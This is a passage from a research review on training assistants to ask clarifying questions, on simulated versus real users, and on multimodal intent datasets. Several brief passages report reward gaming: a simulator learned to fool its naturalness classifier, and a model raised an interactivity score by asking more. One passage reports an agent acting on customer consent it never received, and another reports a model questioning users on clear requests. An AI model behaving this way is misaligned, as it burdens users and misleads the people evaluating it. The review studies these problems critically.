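| Question, future 3: user adds an anecdote | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Question, average of futures | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The draft scores higher as a next reply, 0.45 to 0.39, but the question scores higher over the sampled futures, 0.92 to 0.52. Of the question's 0.40 lead, 0.10 comes from a better speech, 0.05 from less reading and writing, and 0.25 from interactivity. Even if asking had not improved the speech, the question would still have led by 0.30.

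The paper gives the example of a request for a program that splits a text file into words. The untrained model also converted the text to lower case and removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The simulated user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked which method of splitting the user preferred and how to handle errors, and its final program passed every test. A judge of helpfulness that saw only the next reply rated the untrained model's code above the trained model's question, but the reward based on sampled future conversations was much higher for the question.

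### What the training achieved

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write documents, program and solve hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini played the user, with instructions to start with vague requests, avoid effort and make occasional mistakes. They used the rewards to choose good replies for supervised fine-tuning and to build pairs of replies for preference training. They then continued with reinforcement learning or with online DPO, in which the model keeps producing new pairs as it learns.

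They compared the results with those of the same Llama model before training, both with and without instructions to ask clarifying questions. The table includes the version trained with online DPO. The document score measures overlap with a target article.

| Measure | Untrained | Told to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with target | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: tokens per conversation | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
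| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Programming: tests passed (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Programming: tokens per conversation | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Programming: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Mathematics: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |
| Mathematics: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Mathematics: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper reports that task performance improved by an average of 18.5% over the model told to ask. This figure combines three relative gains, the largest of which is 32% in mathematics, where accuracy rose by four percentage points. Instructions alone achieved a good part of the improvement on documents and programming, but the model followed them rigidly and sometimes asked about things that were already clear. In a comparison on documents, rewards for the next reply worked less well than rewards for sampled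 futures, even when the next-reply rewards included all three terms.

Interactivity rose by 46.3% on average, much more than task performance. This is weak evidence that the model understood users better, since interactivity was part of the training reward. The judge's instructions give the highest rating to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", so a model can raise its score by asking more. The length penalty limits this only slightly for documents, where a 50-token question lowers the reward by 0.005.

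A further test shows that training made the model more likely to ask for clarification, even when it had no need to. The test used questions about short stories, and people had labelled each question as ambiguous or clear. After a story about a trip to the zoo with grandparents, for instance, "Where did they go when they left?" could refer to leaving the zoo or to the grandparents going home. CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training. But the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%. GPT-4o answered 96% of the clear questions directly but asked for clarification on only 15% of the ambiguous ones.

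### CollabLLM with people

The researchers also recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Each participant wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Participants first answered questions about their topic so that they would start with a rough idea of what they wanted. They then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the document and the conversation from 1 to 10.

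With CollabLLM, 56.9% of participants rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% with the untrained model. The 17.6% increase in user satisfaction reported in the paper's abstract matches this difference in percentage points, so it concerns the document rather than the conversation. In rating the conversation, 63.8% found CollabLLM highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained model.

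Participants spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the model prompted to ask questions. The second difference is good evidence that training improved the questions rather than just adding more. One participant complained that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". One CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

This is stronger evidence than most work in this area provides, because the people were writing something open-ended and had their own ideas about it. But requiring eight exchanges favours an assistant that is pleasant to talk to in long conversations. Someone who wanted a quick draft could not take it and leave, so the study doesn't show how such users would react to being questioned first. It also didn't count how many details each assistant made up.

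### Sharing the credit among replies

When a conversation ends well, a training method has to assign credit to individual replies. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with eight simulated tasks, such as planning a trip around a user's unstated preferences or guessing what the user is thinking of. In the guessing game, only a correct guess earns a reward, so a question that rules out half the possibilities earns nothing, even if the correct guess depends on it. When the researchers gave each reply only its own reward, training collapsed.

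The method that worked best overall gave equal credit to every reply in a conversation, but scored the conversation higher if it succeeded early:

conversation score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward earned in the first turn, r₂ in the second, and so on. Suppose γ is 0.8 and the only reward is 1 for a correct guess. A correct guess scores 0.64 in the third turn and 0.33 in the sixth. A plain sum would give both conversations a score of 1, so training wouldn't encourage the model to reach the correct guess with fewer questions.

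Qwen3-8B averaged 0.565 over the eight tasks with the early-success score and 0.508 with the plain sum. GPT-4o scored 0.445 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.470. These averages count every test case equally, and 471 of the 1,010 cases were trip planning, so the smaller Qwen3-4B's average rose considerably when its trip-planning score went from 0.14 to 0.51 after training. Part of that gain came from imitation, because all the trained models first learned from GPT-4o's conversations.

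One of the three tasks kept out of training required models to find out what a user wanted when the request was incomplete. Learning to ask about travel preferences helped little on this task, raising Qwen3-4B's score only from 1.74 to 1.81. The much larger Qwen3-32B scored 1.83 without this training.

Equal credit rewards an irrelevant question in a successful conversation as much as the question that led to the answer. Qian and colleagues also tried giving more credit to replies closer in time to a reward, but this gives too little credit to a decisive early question. They concluded that each task may need its own way of recognising a useful step.

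The two best models scored higher on two guessing games when they played with people instead of a simulated user. In the game described above, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.56 with the simulated user to 0.78 with people. The simulated user had answered only "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. The higher score reflects this extra help at least as much as the quality of the questions, and the paper reports no comparison with the untrained models playing with people.

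### Charging for questions that waste the user's time

An early-success bonus treats all questions alike, but some are much harder for the user to answer than others. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, gave each question a price that depends on the effort it demands. They worked with agents that repair software or search for information, and used a language model to make precise requests vague. The simulated user kept the precise version and sorted the agent's questions into three kinds:

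- **Low effort:** the precise request contains the answer. If all the agent's questions are of this kind, it earns a bonus of 0.05.
- **Medium effort:** the user thinks about the question but cannot answer it. Each one costs 0.1.
- **High effort:** the user would have to do some work, such as looking through the code. Each one costs 0.5.

The total reward adds this to a reward for succeeding at the task and a reward for following the user's preferences, such as getting all questions at the start. An agent that succeeds fully (1.0), follows the preference (0.05) and asks only easy questions (0.05) earns 1.10. If one of its questions requires the user to search the code, the agent loses the 0.05 for easy questions and another 0.5, leaving 0.55.

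The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, to find the functions in a program that need changing. The next table gives its scores, from 0 to 100, on vague requests. "Low user effort" is the share of sessions in which every question the agent asked was easy to answer. A session fails this test if the agent gives a wrong solution without asking anything.

| Model and reward | Finding the functions | Low user effort | Fit to preferences |
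|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B, untrained | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Task success and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 |
| All three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on task success alone made the agent just as good at finding the functions, but it left the user's effort unchanged and made the agent worse at following preferences. With all three rewards, the agent asked at least one question in every session with a vague request, up from half before training, and still rarely asked when the request was precise. This is better than CollabLLM's result on clear questions, although this agent had practised on both vague and precise requests.

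The effort score is also unusual in counting a silent wrong guess as a burden on the user, who has to find and correct the mistake. But it doesn't penalize a silent guess that happens to be right, so this reward, like recovered utility, gives the agent no reason to disclose its guesses.

In one study, 33 people with programming experience worked with the trained agent, the untrained one or GPT-5 to repair software, in 300 sessions. The trained agent averaged an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained agent and 3.79 for GPT-5. It solved 71% of the problems, about the same as the untrained agent's 70%, while GPT-5 solved 85%. The trained agent therefore probably got a higher rating than the untrained one because of how it dealt with people.

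The trained agent asked questions in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents, and participants considered the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. Some still complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones, and that it repeated itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. It also asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although it was trained to avoid them. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the simulated user's estimates of effort. Real conditions would probably be harder, because participants could see the full problem description and the correct repair, while programmers with a vague idea of what is wrong have neither.

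### Following a request after the user changes it

Asking good questions early doesn't help if the model later loses track of the answers. Tack and colleagues found that models often fail when users change their requests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, show that merely mentioning a change and then rejecting it also does harm. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, consists of 414 tasks in four versions. In one task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, so the correct answer is $300. The user reveals these facts one at a time and, depending on the version,

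1. continues without interruption;
2. asks two questions about the number of bags, without changing it;
3. suggests two bags instead of four, then accepts the change, which makes the answer $150;
4. suggests two bags, then rejects the change, which leaves the answer at $300.

Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solved 91.7% of the original tasks on average when each task came in a single message. When the facts were spread over several messages, they solved 55.4% without interruption, 51.0% with the extra questions, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. In a larger group of ten models, about 60% of the new errors after a rejection contained the rejected detail. Using a detail the user has explicitly rejected is worse than filling a gap with a guess.

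To correct this, Chen and colleagues developed Intent-OPSD, a training method that uses the model's own skill with single messages. One copy of the model, the teacher, stays fixed and receives the complete task in one message that includes only the facts that still apply. Another copy, the student, receives the full conversation and writes the final answer. At each word of the answer, the method compares the probabilities the two copies assign to every possible next word and adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

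Suppose the user has rejected the change to two bags and the student is about to write the number of bags. The teacher might give "4" a probability of 0.95, while the student gives "4" 0.60 and "2" 0.35 (these numbers are invented). Training then raises the student's probability for "4" and lowers it for "2". If the user had accepted the change, the teacher's message would have specified two bags, and training would have raised the probability for "2" and lowered it for "4". Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared a model with itself, but gave one copy the user's next message instead of a clean statement of the task.

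The researchers trained four open models and compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | No interruption | Extra questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 42.7 | 41.0 | 31.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 55.6 | 51.8 | 43.0 | 39.1 |
| Intent-OPSD | 59.4 | 55.6 | 50.9 | 38.6 |

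Across all four versions, Intent-OPSD scored 10.8 points higher than no training and 3.7 points higher than fine-tuning. Its clearest advantage was on accepted changes. On rejected changes, the problem behind the paper's main finding, it did no better than fine-tuning, and one of the four models, Qwen3-8B, fell from 38% to 23% in mathematics.

All the evidence comes from simulated users with scripted decisions. The teacher also needs a complete and correct statement of what the user currently wants, which the benchmark supplies but an ordinary conversation does not. A real customer may say that two bags would probably do and then move on without accepting or rejecting the change. The assistant should then ask whether the customer wants the change, but Intent-OPSD cannot teach it to ask because it trains only the final answer, not the replies before it.

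## Training against simulated users and testing with people

Most of the methods in the last two sections trained an assistant on conversations with a language model that played the user. Only a few studies then tested the assistant with people. In the 76-person image study, training helped much less with people than in simulated tests. An assistant can learn to handle habits that only the simulated user has, so the value of this training depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real people.

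### Role-playing and fine-tuned simulators

The usual choice is a role-playing simulator, an ordinary assistant model told to act as a user with a particular goal. It is cheap and needs no records of real conversations. But developers train assistant models to write complete, well-organised text, while real users phrase things oddly, leave out details and put little effort into typing.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to simulate users, using real users' messages from about 344,000 English WildChat conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user was trying to achieve. The models learned to write the user's next message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the real user had left. Researchers need the summary to steer the simulator towards a task, but the summaries are deliberately general because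 the simulator mostly repeats a fully detailed one.

To measure how well a model predicts real users' messages, the researchers used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word piece)

A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely word pieces. With the summaries, the larger fine-tuned simulator scored 4.3 on WildChat users it had not seen in training, while a role-playing assistant model of the same size scored 21.4. The advantage also held on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, where the scores were 7.4 and 36.3.

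The choice of simulator also changed how capable an assistant appeared. GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics problems with a role-playing simulator and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but the drop alone does not prove this, because a simulator that left out part of the problem would also lower the score.

### Changing only the simulator

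A more realistic simulator is useful for training only if it produces a better assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulators and keeping everything else the same. After each conversation of up to five turns, two model judges scored the assistant's replies, and the average of their scores was the reward for the whole conversation.

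All the simulators in the main comparison were versions of one 14-billion-parameter model. Three of them role-played users. The first had only a goal and instructions to act like a user, the second began with a real user's opening message, and the third received a description of a type of person, such as someone impatient who expects quick answers. The researchers fine-tuned the fourth on WildChat.

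The researchers tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from WildChat conversations kept out of the training data. The assistant writes the last reply in an existing conversation, and model judges check it against a list of about 11 requirements. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more requirements than its opponent's.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant | Losses to the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
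|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – | 68.4% |
| Role-playing, instructions only | 53.6% | 55.4% | 63.9% |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% | 60.0% |
| Role-playing, types of person | 57.7% | 61.3% | 58.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% | – |

Making the role-play more realistic helped, but fine-tuning the simulator helped more. Compared with the simplest role-play, training with the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing tasks and 10.2 in editing. It made no reliable difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on finding a correct answer. In open-ended tasks, the assistant has to fit its reply to what a particular user wants, which the training rewarded.

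A larger simulator was better only if fine-tuned. Increasing the fine-tuned simulator from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the win rate of the assistant trained with it against the untrained assistant from 67.9% to 75.0%. Replacing the best role-playing simulator with a newer 32-billion-parameter model raised the win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, but the change was not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better.

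WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator because both draw on WildChat. The researchers therefore also tested each assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One of these was a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on conversations from a different period with other assistants. The table shows the judges' scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simplest role-play | Trained with types of person | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
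|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are harder to satisfy than others. The assistant trained with the simplest role-play and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator did equally well when tested with the simplest role-play, but were almost 10 points apart when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator. Researchers who train and test with the same role-playing simulator would miss this difference.

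### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people through Prolific to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic from a list and worked with two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they picked the reply they preferred, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
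|---|---|---|
| Trained with simplest role-play, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with simplest role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the simplest role-play therefore brought no measurable benefit to people, although it had raised the judges' scores by 20 points when the same simulator played the user. This is strong evidence that gains measured with a simulator can disappear with real users. But the study did not test the better role-playing simulators. It also covered only writing, where WildBench had shown some of the largest benefits of fine-tuning, so the 58% may be too high for other tasks.

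Role-play can also be useful for training. CollabLLM learned from a role-playing simulator and did better with people than the untrained model. Its reward was different, though, so what carries over to people probably depends on the reward as well as the simulator.

A preference shows which replies people liked, but not whether the assistant made fewer unwarranted assumptions. One participant preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator because its writing felt "more personal and natural". A personal statement could give that impression because the assistant carefully used what the applicant said, or because it made up a convincing detail. The paper reports no count of invented details, stated guesses or clarifying questions. The side-by-side format may also have favoured guessing, because a finished draft is more attractive than a question.

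The training reward had a similar weakness. The judges saw a summary of the user's goal, but the assistant did not, so a lucky guess about the goal could receive as high a reward as a sound inference.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Fine-tuning on real messages doesn't make a simulator realistic in every setting. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The tasks come from τ-bench, a test of agents that use software to carry out customers' requests. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and the people played the customer described in each task.

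| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When the agent made mistakes, people complained, while simulated customers politely suggested something else. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations with 146 people to 1,856 with simulated users. In three of four kinds of planning task, simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, while people worked step by step.

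These habits make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. An agent trained with customers who supply all their information at once also gets little practice in noticing what is missing.

For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × smaller rate / (simulator's rate + people's rate)

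GPT-4o's rate of short messages gives a score of 100 × 2 × 1.0 / 30.0, or about 7, while identical rates would give 100. When such scores were averaged with measures of task success and user ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0 overall, and groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The fine-tuned simulator from *Flipping the Dialogue* scored 62.0. It sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent, and it put almost twice as many identifying details in each message as people did.

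The agent also succeeded less often with this simulator than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions, which suggests that the simulator may have caused part of GPT-4o's earlier drop to 57.4%.

Simulated feedback was also too positive. People rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's scores exceeded people's by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% overall, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. The study did not test why, but a likely reason is that GPT-5.1 and the agent write in the same polished style, so GPT-5.1 rated as natural some replies that people found robotic. GPT-5.1 also didn't have to get anything done through the conversations it rated. An agent trained on such ratings would be rewarded for exchanges that annoy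 people.

The benchmark's automatic check of the final database was a poor substitute for people's judgement. When the check marked a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time, though known faults in the benchmark may explain part of the disagreement.

### Building more convincing simulators

Role-playing simulators stay on task but sound artificial, while fine-tuned ones sound natural but often leave out details. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to combine the strengths of both by giving a fine-tuned simulator further training with this reward:

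reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the simulator conveys, and the ending term rewards it for stopping only once it has conveyed all of them. A classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones scores naturalness. When the classifier was fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so the researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps.

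The new simulator met all the criteria for a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned simulator of Suh and colleagues. Yet people had preferred the assistant trained with that older simulator, so even a simulator that usually fails these criteria can be useful for training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, imitate particular people. In their method, Turing-RL, a model judge sees some of a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It rates which is real on a scale from 1 (certainly the real one) to 7 (certainly the simulated one):

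reward = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

A rating of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell, earns 0.5. Ratings of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, which removes any incentive to write replies that look more human than a real person's.

In a test with 360 people, participants mistook Turing-RL's simulated chat reply for the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% for a simulator that had only been fine-tuned. On Reddit discussions, Turing-RL raised the figure from 41% to 50%. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% result may mean that Turing-RL exaggerates what people expect a human to sound like. These tests covered single replies, and the researchers left the effect on assistants trained with the simulator to future work. A simulated reply can also sound human without expressing what the real person intended.

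Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used the private notes in ThoughtTrace to train *MIMESIS*, a user simulator from Meta, to write a hidden thought before each message. They also identified 13 user behaviours in that data, such as concealing how they judge an answer, gradually changing the requirements and failing to answer clarifying questions. Further training rewarded the simulator for showing these behaviours at suitable moments without announcing them.

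The researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both with nine other simulators. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with every one, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. No people took part, so it is unclear whether the advantage would extend to real users.

A coaching step raised the average to 31.1. After each reply, another model reads the simulator's hidden thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have done better. Training then gives each word of the original reply a weight between 0 and 1, with a higher weight if the note makes the word more probable. With the method's sensitivity setting at 1, a word whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 gets a weight of 0.75, and one whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2 gets 0.25.

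The hidden thought, like a correction in a user's follow-up message, may contain a preference the agent could not have known. The coaching could then reinforce a guess just because it was right.

### Simulators that rate the assistant

A simulated user's hidden reaction can also serve directly as the reward. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private assessment before each message. The assessment includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training examples after reading WildChat conversations up to and including the user's next message, so the assessments in them are a model's estimates of what users thought, unlike the notes in ThoughtTrace.

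The researchers compared the simulators' ratings with ratings people had given in 909 conversations about mathematics and writing. The correlation was 0.38 for the smallest simulator, compared with 0.24 for a role-playing model of the same size. For the largest simulator it was also 0.38, compared with 0.34 for the role-playing model of that size. The training improved agreement with people's ratings, but even the best agreement was only moderate.

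They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulator in training | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 28.8% |
| Role-playing | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-playing | Simulator's own rating | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without private assessments | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Separate judge | 41.1% |
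| Fine-tuned, with private assessments | Simulator's own rating | 41.4% |

The clearest benefit of using the simulator's own rating is that it cut the computation by more than half. Replacing role-play with ordinary fine-tuning added only 0.8 points in this experiment. It added 4.9 points in the closest comparison by Suh and colleagues, where the role-playing simulator also began with a real opening message. This experiment used smaller models than theirs and scored every turn, so the advantage of fine-tuning seems to depend on the set-up.

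The simulated user's private thoughts include only what a real user could notice, such as a missing part of the answer. This makes the ratings more realistic, but the assistant loses no reward for making an assumption that the user overlooks.

### Users who reveal little

Simulators may also fail to represent the full range of users. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) argues that assistants trained with such simulators serve underrepresented users poorly. One possible remedy is to include difficult users in training. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All* for users from whom the agent receives incomplete information.

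They kept the simulated user the same but replaced some sentences in its replies with a marker for inaudible speech. If a customer gave an order number and asked for a refund to a credit card, the agent might receive only the refund request. The customer did not know anything was missing. The table shows the percentage success rates of agents based on Qwen3.5-4B in a retail test and a booking test.

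| Replies in training | Retail, complete replies | Retail, 40% missing | Booking, complete replies | Booking, 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 69.0 |
| Complete | 53.9 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% of sentences missing | 45.1 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| 40% of sentences missing | 47.1 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 74.8 |

Training with incomplete replies did not reliably help the agent deal with them. On the booking test, the best result from this training was 2.5 points above training with complete replies, but repeated training runs of a single method differed by as much as 6.1 points. Mixing complete and incomplete replies, or removing more sentences as training went on, did not reliably help either.

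Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often after a gap, but its success hardly changed. The researchers also examined 150 moments where a useful detail seemed to have been lost. Restoring the original reply raised the reward by 11.0 points. A single request to repeat the reply recovered 41% of that gain, or 25% in the 105 cases left after the researchers corrected a selection error. Asking after every gap recovered 12%.

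Bao and colleagues had more success with a method that assigns credit to individual replies more precisely. Before each action, the agent privately writes down what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried. The method uses these notes to match replies given in the same situation in different conversations, then compares the outcomes. In the paper's constructed example, two attempts ask for a missing day and eventually succeed, while a third books without it and fails. Ordinary training scores every reply in the failed attempt −1. The new method subtracts a further 1.09 from the reply that booked too early.

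With 40% of sentences missing, this raised the 4B agent's booking success to 81.5%, compared with 74.8% for ordinary training. The same method reached 80.8% after training only on complete replies, so most of the improvement came from assigning credit better. The experiment involved no people, and the "inaudible" marker made every gap visible, whereas someone who forgets to mention a detail leaves no such sign.

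The study also measured how often the agent assumed consent it had not received. When a retail customer's "yes" to a proposed action was among the missing sentences, the untrained agent asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. Ordinary training with complete replies raised the agent's success rate, but it then went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final database, so the agent was not penalized for acting without permission if the customer would have agreed.

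## Recognising intentions from speech, faces and gestures

The training methods described so far use typed text, which leaves out the speaker's tone and facial expression. The same sentence, "Well, that was quick", is praise if a colleague says it brightly, a joke if they laugh, and a taunt if they say it slowly with raised eyebrows after an hour's wait. Researchers therefore also train models on recordings, whose sound and picture can help show what the speaker meant.

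### Datasets made from television comedies

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) built *MIntRec*, the first dataset for this purpose, from the American sitcom *Superstore*. They used the subtitle timings to cut the video and sound into single utterances, which average seven words and 2.4 seconds. Several characters are often on screen at once, so software tracked their faces and compared their lip movements with the sound to identify the speaker.

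The researchers listed 20 intentions. Eleven express an emotion or attitude, such as complaining, joking or taunting, and nine pursue a goal, such as advising or asking for help. Five students labelled each clip using the words, sound and picture. The researchers kept a clip if at least three students chose the same label, and discarded clips that fitted none of the 20 intentions. This left 2,224 clips. In one, the words suggest that the speaker is complaining about someone, but a cheerful face and tone show that it is a joke.

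*MIntRec2.0* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the collection to 15,040 utterances in 1,245 conversations from *Superstore*, *Friends* and *The Big Bang Theory*, and added ten labels, including doubting, warning and explaining. Three students labelled each clip, and a label needed two matching votes. The students' agreement averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. The researchers discarded clips that received three different votes, but this time they kept the 5,736 clips that fitted none of the 30 labels and marked them "out of scope".

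These clips can teach a model not to force a label onto everything. When a training clip is out of scope, the method pushes the model towards giving all 30 labels equal probability. In testing, the model rejects a clip if every label's probability is below that label's threshold:

threshold = max(0.5, 1 − spread)

The spread measures how far the model's probabilities for that label typically fell below 1 in training. With a spread of 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so a probability of 0.6 for "joke" is too low to assign that label. Training one model on out-of-scope clips as well raised its accuracy on the whole test set from 44.8% to 56.2%, while its accuracy on clips that fit a label fell only from 60.6% to 60.1%. The model could learn to reject out-of-scope clips only because the researchers had kept such clips, which the first dataset excluded.

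### Combining words, sound and picture

A typical system first turns each channel into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A language model does this for the words, a speech model for the sound and an image model for the frames that show the speaker. The system then combines the three. One widely used method, MAG-BERT, adjusts each word's vector using the sound and picture, so "quick" said with a sneer gets a different vector from "quick" said with a smile.

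Combining is hardest when the channels conflict, because a simple mixture can cancel out the very contrast that reveals a joke. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Inconsistency via Cognitive Dual-Pathway Reasoning for Intent Recognition*, deal with this by computing two representations and mixing them:

final = (1 − λ) × shared view + λ × weighted channels

The shared representation combines all three channels and emphasises what they have in common. The second representation keeps the channels separate and weights each one partly by how certain its own prediction is. The value of λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how strongly the channels conflict.

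The method works on vectors, but invented probabilities can illustrate it. Suppose a remark is either criticism or a joke. The probability of criticism is 0.90 from the words, 0.60 from the voice and 0.05 from the face. A plain average gives 0.52, which favours criticism. If the system gives the voice a weight of only 0.1 because its prediction is uncertain, the words 0.4 and the face 0.5, the weighted average is 0.45. With λ at 0.8, combining the weighted and plain averages gives 0.46, so the system labels the remark a joke.

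A single label hides that very narrow margin. When the channels strongly disagree, an assistant could instead check what the speaker meant.

### How much do tone and expression add?

Zhang and colleagues measured each channel's contribution by training models on MIntRec with some channels left out. The table gives accuracy in percent for a text classifier, for MAG-BERT, and for two people who had studied the labelled training clips.

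| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words only | 70.9 |
| Words and sound | 72.2 |
| Words and picture | 72.1 |
| Words, sound and picture | 72.7 |
| People | 85.5 |

Adding the face and voice to the words raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about eight of the 445 test clips. The benefit was much larger for intentions that depend on delivery. F1 scores (out of 100) rose from 27 to 39 for jokes with the best of three combining methods, and from 16 to 26 for taunts. Scores for apologies and thanks barely rose, since words like "sorry" already identify them. The experiment always included the words, so it doesn't show how much a model could infer from the face and voice alone.

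A better language model can help more than extra channels. *Text Takes Over* (Mullick, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that Mistral-7B, given only the words, beat most models that combined channels, by about 9% on MIntRec and 4% on MIntRec2.0. In more than 90% of the clips, recognising the intention required the words, alone or with another channel. Filtering the datasets to reduce this bias towards text removed over 70% of MIntRec and over half of MIntRec2.0, and every model did much worse on what remained. A good score on these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a model can read faces or voices.

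*Deep Learning Approaches for Multimodal Intent Recognition*, a survey by Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025), describes other datasets, including MC-EIU, which covers television series in English and Mandarin, and MINE, which consists of social media posts. CMSLIU is the most useful for isolating tone because its speakers say the same Chinese sentences with different intentions.

### Current scores

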